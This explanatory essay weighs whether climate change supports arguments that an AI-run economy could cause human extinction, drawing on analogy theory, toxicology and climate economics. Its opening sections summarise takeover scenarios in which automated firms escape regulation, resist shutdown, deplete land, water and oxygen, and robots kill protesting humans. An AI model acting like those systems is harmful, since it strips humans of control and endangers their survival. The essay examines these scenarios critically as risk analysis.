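# What climate change can and cannot show about human extinction as a side effect of AI

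## What is the argument from climate change to AI-caused extinction?

Climate change is the warming of the Earth, caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. People burn these fuels for electricity, heat and transport, not to warm the planet, but the carbon dioxide they release collects in an atmosphere that everyone shares. The planet has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since preindustrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, which covers the UN Environment Programme's latest review of emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), on the same review, reports emissions equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2025 and warming that could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue.

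Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers point to fossil fuels when they argue that AI could kill everyone without any person or machine wanting that result. They imagine many competing AI systems running an economy that uses up or poisons what humans need to live. Climate change makes this idea easier to take seriously because it is a real case of many actors damaging conditions they all live in. But it has not come near killing everyone, and few people expect it to. Michael J. D. Vermeer (2025), writing in Scientific American after studying several ways AI might wipe out humanity, concluded that even if AI sped up ordinary climate change, people would find new places to live, at the poles if necessary.

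In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) ask whether something as diffuse as an industry could threaten the world. Their example is the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies in many countries interfere with regulation. They suggest that an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly and much faster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also uses a climate analogy, to argue that an AI catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms instead of arriving as one decisive event.

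### Extinction and what falls short of it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as no living members of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived. The paper distinguishes extinction from two other outcomes. In irreversible civilisational collapse, humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future and any realistic means of regaining it, though people might remain numerous and well fed.

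Writers on AI risk do not always distinguish between these outcomes. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that, read literally, this could also cover a world with nobody left to regain it. The difference matters because the outcomes need different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach all the survivors, because people live in many kinds of places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

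Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans as an unintended by-product of activity with some other purpose. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar distinction for a world where AIs have already seized power. Their industrial expansion might kill humans by default, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. An AI that actively wanted people dead would be a separate danger. Unintended effects can still be foreseen. Governments have known for decades that emissions warm the planet, even though nobody emits for that purpose.

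In this argument, habitability means the physical conditions humans need to live: tolerable temperatures, breathable air, water, and land for food. Climate researchers usually apply the word to particular places. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's body for assessing climate science, defines a habitable place in its glossary, *Annex I*, as one that protects people from hazards to survival and has adequate space, food and fresh water. In *Defining Habitability*, Wrathall, de Sherbinin and colleagues (2023) also require safety, resilient livelihoods and a capacity to adapt.

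Wrathall and colleagues' wider definition of habitability suits the study of migration, but a place can fail it long before human life there becomes physically impossible. A 2026 UN report warned that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*. Rising seas there turn fresh water salty and push floods further inland. This loss is real but local, and for environmental damage to cause extinction, habitability would have to fail everywhere people could still go. Wrathall and colleagues point out that people have devised ways to live in deserts and polar regions.

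A multipolar world has many powerful actors, none of which can dominate the rest, while a unipolar world has one dominant actor. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on which of the two to expect, applies these terms to superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human. In the stories that follow, the actors are mostly companies and robots.

### Two stories about an AI economy

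The older story is the "production web", from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, technology companies sell a "management assistant", software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their job. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so automation spreads, and the most automated firms negotiate and close deals fastest. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy, along with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Eventually these companies supply all of one another's needs and can run without outside input.

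For a long time humans benefit from this. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the firms, since antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. The firms stop using banks, and regulators lose the record of their transactions. Each company is roughly maximising production in its sector, but a large, opaque network of parameters left over from the early days of the software determines what it does. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives do not include human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to meeting basic needs, for anyone to stop them. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which Critch describes as critical to humans and not to machines, dwindle until nobody can survive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has disputed the story with Critch.

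Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, but countries with strict rules loosen them to avoid falling behind countries with lax ones. In a fast version, automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that each take about six hours to assemble and produce five more every day until their resources run out. All the versions end the same way. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce drives the outcome whichever firm, bank or government performs a given step, and calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if one walker wanders off and someone else takes the lead. If the production web works like that, fixing or shutting down one company or AI system would not be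 enough to prevent it.

Critch and Russell retold the story two years later with a less final ending. In their version, climate conditions deteriorate along with land, water and oxygen, and humanity has to decide when and how to stop the web by physical means. At best, a shutdown succeeds but causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, there is a war with the automated companies, or humanity perishes before it can organise a defence. They compare the web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and the materials in seawater, needs nothing from humans, and sometimes makes toxins that harm swimmers. Once the companies in the web can sustain one another without humans, nothing in their production or consumption gives them a reason to protect people.

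*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a different route to mass death. It defines an omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and sorts omnicides by who, if anyone, intended to kill. In its scenario of an unintentional omnicide, language models routinely handle business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots and argue over their moral rights, and some jurisdictions eventually grant certain robots legal rights on a par with those of humans. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon account for most of the world's production and consumption. Humans become a minority of both customers and voters.

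Then, in region after region, covering fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food on them. Food supplies dwindle, and some regions become more polluted with substances that are toxic to humans but don't affect machines. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture as an industry, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy.

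The farmland story resembles climate change less than the production web does. The soil could still grow wheat, but people go hungry because machines outbid them for it and they no longer have the political power to keep it. Emissions reach everyone through the air without any such transaction, and only the pollution in the farmland story works that way. Humans also lose control well before they starve, so disempowerment explains much of why they die. Critch and Tsimerman introduce the scenario as one in which all humans die, but the story describes the deaths of only "most remaining humans", which fits their definition of omnicide but not the strict definition of extinction.

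Both stories describe possibilities and are not forecasts. Critch and Tsimerman write that the events are not inevitable and that they hope to help people prevent them. They wrote the stories because people who hear that AI might cause extinction tend to ask "But how?". In the earlier post, Critch takes no position on how fast a production web could form in reality. Critch has estimated the probability of this kind of extinction elsewhere, but the stories include no estimate. A reader can check whether each step in a story could lead to the next, but this doesn't show how likely the steps are, and a story with a dozen steps could be interrupted at any of them.

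### The argument, step by step

With the climate record on one side and these stories on the other, it is easy to slide from "this sort of thing happens" to "this could kill us all". The argument behind that slide has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Actors who did not coordinate have damaged the habitability they share, though none of them intended to.
2. AI economies will contain many actors who do not coordinate.
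3. Damage of this kind can grow until no humans are left.
4. Therefore, human extinction as a side effect of an AI economy is a serious possibility.

Critch and Russell use fossil fuels to show that an industry can become hard to stop. This is a more modest claim than that an industry can kill everyone. A reader who treats the two claims as the same ends up with the longer argument, which is not quite the one Critch and Russell make.

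The steps of the argument are different kinds of claim. The premise about past damage (1) is a mechanism claim, that a certain causal process can operate, supported by a case in which it did. The premise that damage can grow until nobody is left (3) is a severity claim, about how bad the result can become. The conclusion (4) is a probability claim, about how likely a result is, since a "serious" possibility has to be more than merely possible. The premise about AI economies (2) is a prediction, so it is also a probability claim, although the word "will" leaves no room for uncertainty.

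Climate change is direct evidence only for the mechanism claim, and it is strong evidence there because it is an actual instance of the process. It does not show how many independent AI systems a future economy will contain or whether they will manage to coordinate, and it is not an example of damage growing until everyone is dead. It might help with those questions indirectly, but only if we assume something further, such as that automated companies would respond to shared damage much as oil companies and governments have.

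A little notation from Sienicki and Sienicki makes it easier to see how much is missing. Let F be the hazardous process, in this case uncoordinated AI companies damaging the conditions humans need. Let Q be the probability that humans avoid extinction if F occurs. The probability that F occurs and extinction follows is then

P(F) × (1 − Q).

The mechanism claim and the prediction about AI economies both concern P(F), the chance that the process gets going. The severity claim concerns Q, the chance that the process stops short of extinction once it gets going, but it implies only that Q is less than 1. If P(F) were 0.9, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of extinction by this route would be 45 per cent with a Q of 0.5, and about 1 in 11,000 with a Q of 0.9999. Both results are consistent with all three premises.

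Choosing between such figures requires a different kind of evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who argues for extinction to explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. They add that an estimate means little unless it specifies a time period. For the production web, that would mean explaining why nobody shuts down the factories while some farmland remains, and why no group of people finds enough air, water and food to survive.

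## How can a past case support a claim about a future one?

A precedent is a past or present case that someone offers as evidence about a case that has not happened. When people cite climate change to support a claim about AI, climate change is the source case, which we already know about, and an economy run by many AI systems is the target case, which we want to learn about. Philosophers study this reasoning as argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its basic form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature or a similar one.

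A past case never establishes a claim about a future one with certainty. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha's book on analogy, Kenny Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people tend to use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. An economy run entirely by AI systems is such a subject, since nobody has observed one.

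### What makes one analogy better than another

In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets have living creatures, because they orbit the Sun as Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse showed how to lay out such arguments as a table with a column for each case. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between columns. For example, both Earth and Mars have moons. Vertical relations connect the features within one column, such as any effect the Moon has in sustaining life on Earth. Reid listed several horizontal similarities, but adding more would not have helped his argument much unless moons and rotation help produce life.

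Hesse wanted the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected any analogy in which the target turns out to lack an essential property of the source. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, and on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved. In Hesse's layout, the argument from climate change looks like this:

| Climate change (source case) | AI economy (target case) |
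|---|---|
| Many companies and governments, none in charge of the rest | Many AI-run companies, none in charge of the rest |
| They share an atmosphere | They share air, water and land with humans |
| Each gains from activity that damages what they share | Each gains from activity that damages what humans need |
| The damage has continued for decades after people understood it | The damage would continue after people understood it (inferred) |
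| No extinction | Extinction? |

When we argue by analogy, we infer that a feature of a past case will also appear in a future one. Climate change has not caused human extinction, so an analogy with it cannot show that AI will.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that is capable of generalisation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha presents this as two conditions. "Prior association" requires a clear connection, in the source case, between the known similarities and the feature we want to infer. "Potential for generalization" requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, and no critical difference between the cases. Suppose we know that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with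 a given surface area. To judge the guess, we would check whether anything the proof about rectangles relies on fails in three dimensions, and we could ignore the many other differences between rectangles and boxes.

The same check helps sort the differences between oil companies and AI systems. The fact that AI systems run on chips may be irrelevant, but a polluter that needs clean air has a reason to stop polluting, so whether AI systems need breathable air could matter a great deal.

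Counting similarities can even give the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so the analogy better supports the claim that Mars had life then than the claim that it has life now.

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that each inference must instead be justified by a local fact about the two cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy". Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the Moon and grow until they joined the advancing bright edge, just as sunrise lights mountain peaks on Earth before it reaches the plains. He concluded that the Moon has mountains, and used geometry to calculate that the highest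 rose about four miles. The inference succeeds because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way on both bodies. The Moon also has large depressions that look like seas, but it would be wrong to infer that they hold water. Galileo could not have learned which inference to trust by counting the similarities between the Earth and the Moon.

An analogy can also be good for one purpose and poor for another. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. According to Norton, the model accurately predicted the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but predicted the spacing of its energy levels badly. Climate change might likewise be a good guide to how slowly industries respond to shared damage, but a poor one to how bad the damage can get.

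Norton's approach helps less when the fact that would justify the inference is unclear or is itself in dispute. Bartha (2020) raises this objection in an encyclopedia entry, and it applies to AI economies because we don't know whether automated companies would treat shared damage as oil companies have. But Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal formal scheme for analogies exists. Their disagreement has little effect on the climate argument, since both philosophers would have us look for facts about AI economies instead of adding up resemblances.

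### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Toxicologists face a version of this problem. They want to know whether a substance harms people, but they can't poison people to find out, so they test it on animals. Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about when such results carry over. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, the main obstacle is circularity. To apply results from rats to humans, researchers need to know that the substance works the same way in both, but if they already knew how it works in humans, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

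Steel's solution is "comparative process tracing". Researchers work out the stages of the mechanism in the animal, then compare the two species only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Reiss (2017) counts a difference as important if it involves a feature responsible for the causal relation, as the digestive system is for many claims about toxicity. Late stages are especially informative if earlier stages can affect the outcome only through them. If the poison's effect reaches such a stage in both species, earlier differences did not block it.

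Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get more liver cancer, but many of them also carry hepatitis B, a virus that causes liver cancer on its own. To judge whether humans are more like rats or mice, Steel compares how the three species metabolise aflatoxins. The first phase is similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice neutralise the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, the remaining product binds to DNA and produces a characteristic mutation, which also appears in human cells in laboratory dishes. Steel concluded that rats are a better guide than mice to how aflatoxins affect humans.

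Later work on liver cells complicates this. In *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, mouse and rat cells neutralised the toxin in a similar way, through a pathway whose products did not form in human cells. The neutralising stage alone therefore can't easily explain why rats get cancer and mice don't. The DNA stage still separates the two, because mouse cells had less DNA damage and repaired it quickly. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn that our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete, which seems to apply even to aflatoxin after decades of study.

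An AI economy is harder to reason about than aflatoxin. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that people had already eaten the toxin and developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether one had caused the other. In a prediction, neither the cause nor the effect has occurred yet in the target. Khosrowi's example is a plan to give out free bed nets against malaria. Nets only work if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics from a region that has never had nets can't show what people there will do with them. Researchers could still test part of the causal chain by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide used on the nets, and ask residents how they would use a net.

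The chemistry of air does not depend on who pollutes it, so scientists can already calculate a good deal about the physical stages of the mechanism, even though nobody can observe thousands of automated companies sharing an atmosphere for fifty years. They can say much less about the economic and political stages.

The new situation may also remove whatever made the old pattern hold. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, who described an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. Then landowners found that rented harvesting machines suited the tighter schedule better than hired labourers. They no longer needed the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies they had used to secure their poorer neighbours' labour, and the arrangement broke down. Even a careful, accurate study of the village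 before the project would have been a bad forecast. Our precedents for industrial pollution all come from economies that needed human workers and customers, but in the production web story the economy stops needing them.

### Dose and response

Even if comparing mechanisms makes us confident that something harmful to rats is also harmful to people, we still don't know how much of it would kill a person. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, follow Steel in noting that mechanisms must match more closely to support a claim about how much an exposure raises the risk of cancer than a claim that it raises the risk at all. The International Agency for Research on Cancer separates these two claims. It puts processed meat in its top category, "carcinogenic to humans", because there is strong evidence that it causes cancer. The category doesn't measure how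 many cancers processed meat causes.

To estimate a lethal dose, toxicologists need a dose-response curve, which gives the share of a group that a substance harms at each dose. One observation can't supply the curve. Imagine a poison that kills 1 animal in 100 at a dose of one unit. Each of the following curves fits that observation (the numbers are invented, and *d* is the dose in units):

| Assumption | Share killed | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
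|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit carries the same independent risk | 1 − 0.99^*d* | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Danger builds up faster than the dose | 1 − 0.99^(*d*²) | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Only 1 animal in 20 is susceptible | 0.05 × (1 − 0.8^*d*) | 1% | 4% | 5% |

A hundred units of the poison could kill almost every animal or almost none, and the result at one unit doesn't show which is more likely. To find out, a toxicologist would have to test higher doses or learn why some animals resist the poison. Theory can help too. The UK's Committee on Carcinogenicity bases its approach to a substance partly on how the substance causes cancer. Most substances that cause cancer without damaging genes have a threshold, a dose below which they show no effect.

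Killing everyone can also take far more than killing most people, even if everyone is equally vulnerable. On the first curve in the table, 69 units kill half of any population, but it takes about 2,270 units to bring the expected number of survivors among eight billion people below one.

The 1.4°C of warming so far supports the mechanism claim, but it is a small change, and the severity claim is about extreme ones. Anything that stops the process before it becomes extreme limits the damage. The limit could be physical (the fuel runs out), economic (pollution cuts into the polluters' own profits) or political (governments ban the activity in time).

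The comparison with poison fails in one respect, because a laboratory rat can't refuse the next dose, but people can see damage growing and try to stop it. The dose therefore depends partly on how people respond, and evidence about past behaviour is most useful for judging whether it will keep rising.

### From possible to likely

Often, an analogy is meant only to persuade people to take an idea seriously. In an encyclopedia entry, Bartha distinguishes this from giving the idea a degree of probability, and warns that it is difficult to translate one into the other. Darwin wrote that the analogy with breeding domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree".

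One case is enough to show that something is possible. If doctors trace a death to a certain mushroom, that mushroom can kill. To say how likely it is to kill, they would also need to know how many people ate it and lived. People who cite a precedent have usually picked it because the thing they fear happened there, and they may not have counted the cases where similar conditions didn't lead to it. How much a long record without the feared result should lower its probability depends on how likely that record was under each hypothesis.

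Several dissimilar precedents are stronger evidence than one. Researchers have found that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar, causes cancer in eight animal species. Wilde and Parkkinen argue that this makes the result less likely to come from a quirk of one species. We can't tell from climate change alone whether decades of slow progress are typical of shared damage or peculiar to fossil fuels.

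People also argue from an easy case to a hard one, reasoning that whoever failed at the easy problem will fail at the hard one. In aflatoxin research, for example, Trott notes that rats had less of the relevant DNA damage than human cells did, so the effect in rats might be a lower limit on the effect in humans. But the rat figures came from living animals and the human figures from cells in dishes, which could explain the gap.

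A past failure supports a prediction of future failure only if the future problem is at least as hard in every respect that matters. A student who fails a quiz that doesn't count towards the grade may pass a harder final exam because the exam is worth studying for. Whether failure on climate change predicts failure on AI therefore depends on whether people failed because the problem was beyond them or because too few of them thought it urgent. Even a sound argument of this type concerns only whether anyone would stop the damage, not how far it would go if nobody did.

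### A test for the climate precedent

We can adapt Steel's method to the argument about AI. We can break the route to extinction into stages, then ask which stage the precedent covers and what limits the damage at the other stages.

| Stage | What climate change provides | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors damage conditions that humans need | An actual case | Cleaner ways to make the same things |
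| They carry on after the damage is clear | An actual case, though some have cut emissions | Laws, treaties, forced shutdowns |
| Habitability fails everywhere | No case | Physical limits, or the polluters' own need for a habitable planet |
| Nobody survives by moving, adapting or sheltering | No case | Refuges, stored food, technology |

Evidence that the limits would fail at the last two stages has to come from somewhere other than climate change. The climate precedent does not settle the second stage either, because AI companies might be easier or harder to stop than oil companies.

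## What does climate change show about actors who fail to coordinate?

In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The air then held about 356 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The figure for 2026 is 427.7, 54 per cent above the preindustrial level, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Governments already knew about the problem in 1992, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the rise since then.

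Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year from 2016, so the world now emits over 50 per cent more than it did in 1990. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and land use are heading for a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. The fossil part will probably fall by about 0.4 per cent, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall largely to the conflict with Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. Emissions from peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia more than offset the fall.

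The UN projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, but governments have pledged to do more. Mail & Guardian reports that the figure would be 2.6°C if they kept their pledges and followed them with similar efforts, or about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. In the UN's lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then declines, but that would require a 45 per cent cut over the same ten years.

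### The free-rider model

Economists usually explain this record as free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while every country shares the benefit, so each would rather leave the cutting to others. A numerical example from the economist Scott Barrett makes the problem concrete. In Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, each country that cuts pays a cost of 4, and its cut is worth 3 to every country, itself included. With two countries, the results are:

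| | B cuts | B emits |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A emits** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by emitting whether B cuts (3 instead of 2) or emits (0 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both emit and get 0, even though each would get 2 if both cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country wants this outcome, but neither can avoid it by changing only its own policy.

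### Why treaties tend to be shallow

The obvious remedy is for countries to agree to cut emissions together. Courts can enforce agreements within a country, but there is no world government to make countries join a treaty or stay in it. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member must be better off in the treaty than out of it.

This works with two countries. If A leaves, B has no reason to keep cutting emissions alone, so leaving lowers A's payoff from 2 to 0.

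Now suppose there are five countries and three have joined the treaty. Each member gets 5, because the three cuts are worth 9 to it and its own cut costs 4. If one leaves, the other two keep cutting, because they get 2 each that way and nothing if they stop. The country that left then gets 6 instead of 5. Countries leave bigger treaties for the same reason, until only two members are left. Those two get 2 each, and the three outsiders get 6 each. If all five had cut, each would have got 11. With 200 countries, the treaty would still have two members and would deliver 1 per cent of the possible gain.

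The members could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone leaves. But when many countries benefit from one another's cuts, carrying out the threat hurts the members too, so they would be tempted to overlook the departure. A country thinking of leaving knows that. Barrett finds the same limit when countries meet year after year and can punish one another over time.

Large treaties can hold, but Barrett concludes that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. In another of his examples, each country's cut costs it 149 and is worth 1 to each of 150 countries. If every country cuts, each pays 149 and receives 150, a net gain of 1. If one country left, the other 149 would each be paying 149 to receive 149, so they would lose nothing by abandoning their cuts too. They can therefore credibly threaten to do so, which keeps every country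 in the treaty.

Barrett (1994) argued that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly predicts that environmental treaties will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. The Paris Agreement of 2015, in which countries set their own targets, looks broad and shallow. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett (2015) asked whether 195 states agreed to it because it required so little of them. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, also describe the coordination up to then as shallow, and consider the deep cooperation needed to address climate change much harder to organise.

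In Barrett's very simple model, countries are identical and either cut emissions or don't, and he says little about partial cooperation. He also applies the model only to relations between states, because companies can sign contracts that courts enforce. Companies in an AI economy would start out under governments that could tax them or shut them down, so they would face Barrett's problem only if they escaped those governments, as they do in the production web story. Governments might face it sooner, if each feared losing its AI industry to countries with looser rules.

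### Is free-riding the right explanation?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that climate inaction comes mostly from conflict inside each country, not from a failure of countries to coordinate. The conflict is between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal and oil producers, and those who would gain. On their account, a government does little when the losers are stronger at home, whatever other governments are doing.

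Aklin and Mildenberger reason that if governments were mainly worried about free-riders, they would match their efforts to those of other countries and hold back until a treaty dealt with free-riding. Their review of what states have done found instead that governments have adopted climate policies whether or not others did, and with or without such a treaty in force. Recent events seem to fit this finding. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, yet around two-thirds of all countries have submitted new pledges, although pledges are easier to make than policies.

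Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action imply neither expectation, so the review isn't evidence against those models. This objection has some force. In the table above, emitting is A's best choice whether or not B cuts, so A has no reason to match B. The models also don't imply the second expectation once countries can choose how much to cut, because each will then make some cheap cuts for its own benefit without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their position in a response, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

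A better test would start from something the model does imply. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derive one. Let *A* be the total cut by all countries, *b*(*A*) the benefit that each person gets from it, and *c*(*a*) the cost to each person in a country that cuts by *a* per head. If the country has *P* people and its government cares only about them, the government will keep cutting until

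*P* × *b*′(*A*) = *c*′(*a*).

The left side is the value to the whole country of cutting one more tonne, and the right side is the cost of cutting it. That cost is also the carbon price the government has to set to achieve the cut. Carbon prices should therefore be proportional to population, because a big country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts.

The United States has roughly thirty times as many people as Sweden, so if they differed in nothing else, its carbon price should be about thirty times as high. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, while the United States has no national carbon price. This comparison is weak evidence because the two countries differ in much besides population. But when Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices around the world in 2020, allowing for differences such as income per head and projected climate damage, they found no sign that larger countries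 set higher prices.

This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier review, because the prediction follows from a standard version of the model. But it covers only one year, and measuring only carbon prices understates the efforts of countries that rely on regulations or subsidies. There is also some contrary evidence. In the pledges before the Paris conference, countries with less at stake showed signs of doing less and relying on the efforts of others.

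Experts closer to the negotiations tend to blame domestic opposition. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey by Kornek and colleagues (2020) of people involved in the UN climate convention and the IPCC. Respondents rated opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, as the most important obstacle overall. Fewer respondents gave a high rating to free-riding than to most of the other obstacles listed.

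Domestic conflict seems the better explanation of why some countries do more than others. It is harder to say why the world as a whole does too little, since there is only one world to observe. Both explanations could be partly right. A government might face strong opposition from its oil industry and also see little point in a hard political fight when most of the benefit would go to foreigners.

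The two explanations suggest different lessons for AI. If free-riding is the main problem, people who want to prevent shared damage should concentrate on agreements that AI companies and governments can't profitably abandon. If the problem is domestic conflict, even a perfect agreement might fail, because those who profit from the damage could stop governments from signing it or carrying it out. Critch and Russell's example of oil companies that interfere with regulation fits the domestic explanation, since an industry can become hard to stop this way even in a country with no rivals.

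### Whose interests does the damage harm?

Many of those who emit the most greenhouse gases are not the ones who suffer most from climate change. The G20 group of large economies produces three-quarters of global emissions, and the small island states that are losing fresh water to the sea emit very little. According to Daily Sabah, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst". This complicates the common description of climate change as actors damaging their own interests. The free-rider model makes the same assumption, since everyone in it would be better off if everyone cut emissions.

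Suppose we change Barrett's example so that each cut is worth only 1 to A, perhaps because A is rich and has a cool climate, but still costs A 4 to make. A is now better off if neither country cuts, which gives it 0, than if both do, which gives it −2. By continuing to emit, A harms B's interests but not its own, and it won't agree to a joint cut unless B pays for it or can penalise A for refusing.

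Emitters differ in how much they gain and lose from emissions. A farmer in a hot country who burns diesel may well lose more from everyone's emissions than the fuel is worth, while the owner of an oil company may come out ahead. People who will be alive in 2100 had no say. Emitters share an atmosphere, but they don't share the harm equally, and not all of them would gain from stopping. Emissions are therefore "against their interests" if the phrase refers to humanity as a whole, but not if it refers to some of the actors who matter most.

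Climate change is partly a case of actors ruining themselves and partly the more familiar case of some people profiting at the expense of others. If it were clearly the first, it would suggest that even AI companies with a strong stake in clean air might destroy it. Because it is a mix of both, it supports that conclusion less strongly.

### How far the damage has been corrected

In November 2015, just before the Paris conference, Barrett called the climate negotiations a failure "by any measure". He told Marketplace that emissions had risen year after year, with no sign that the increase was slowing (*Could 'free riders' derail climate talks?*, 2015).

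Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed to 0.3 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025, from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Projected warming has also fallen, from about 4°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, according to the newspaper Dawn, to 2.8°C under current policies.

Part of the reason is that solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than expected, according to the UN's summary of its 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The summary also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Carbon Brief reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. China accounts for half of the emissions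 that renewables and electric vehicles avoid.

Coordination may have contributed less to this improvement than it seems. If new technology lowered the cost of a cut from 4 to 2 in the two-country table, a country that cut alone would get 1 instead of −1. Cutting would then be its best choice whatever the other did, and the dilemma would disappear without a treaty. However, the UN Environment Programme credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Cheaper technology and the agreement could both have mattered, since governments subsidised solar panels long before they were cheap, and some did so for the sake of the climate.

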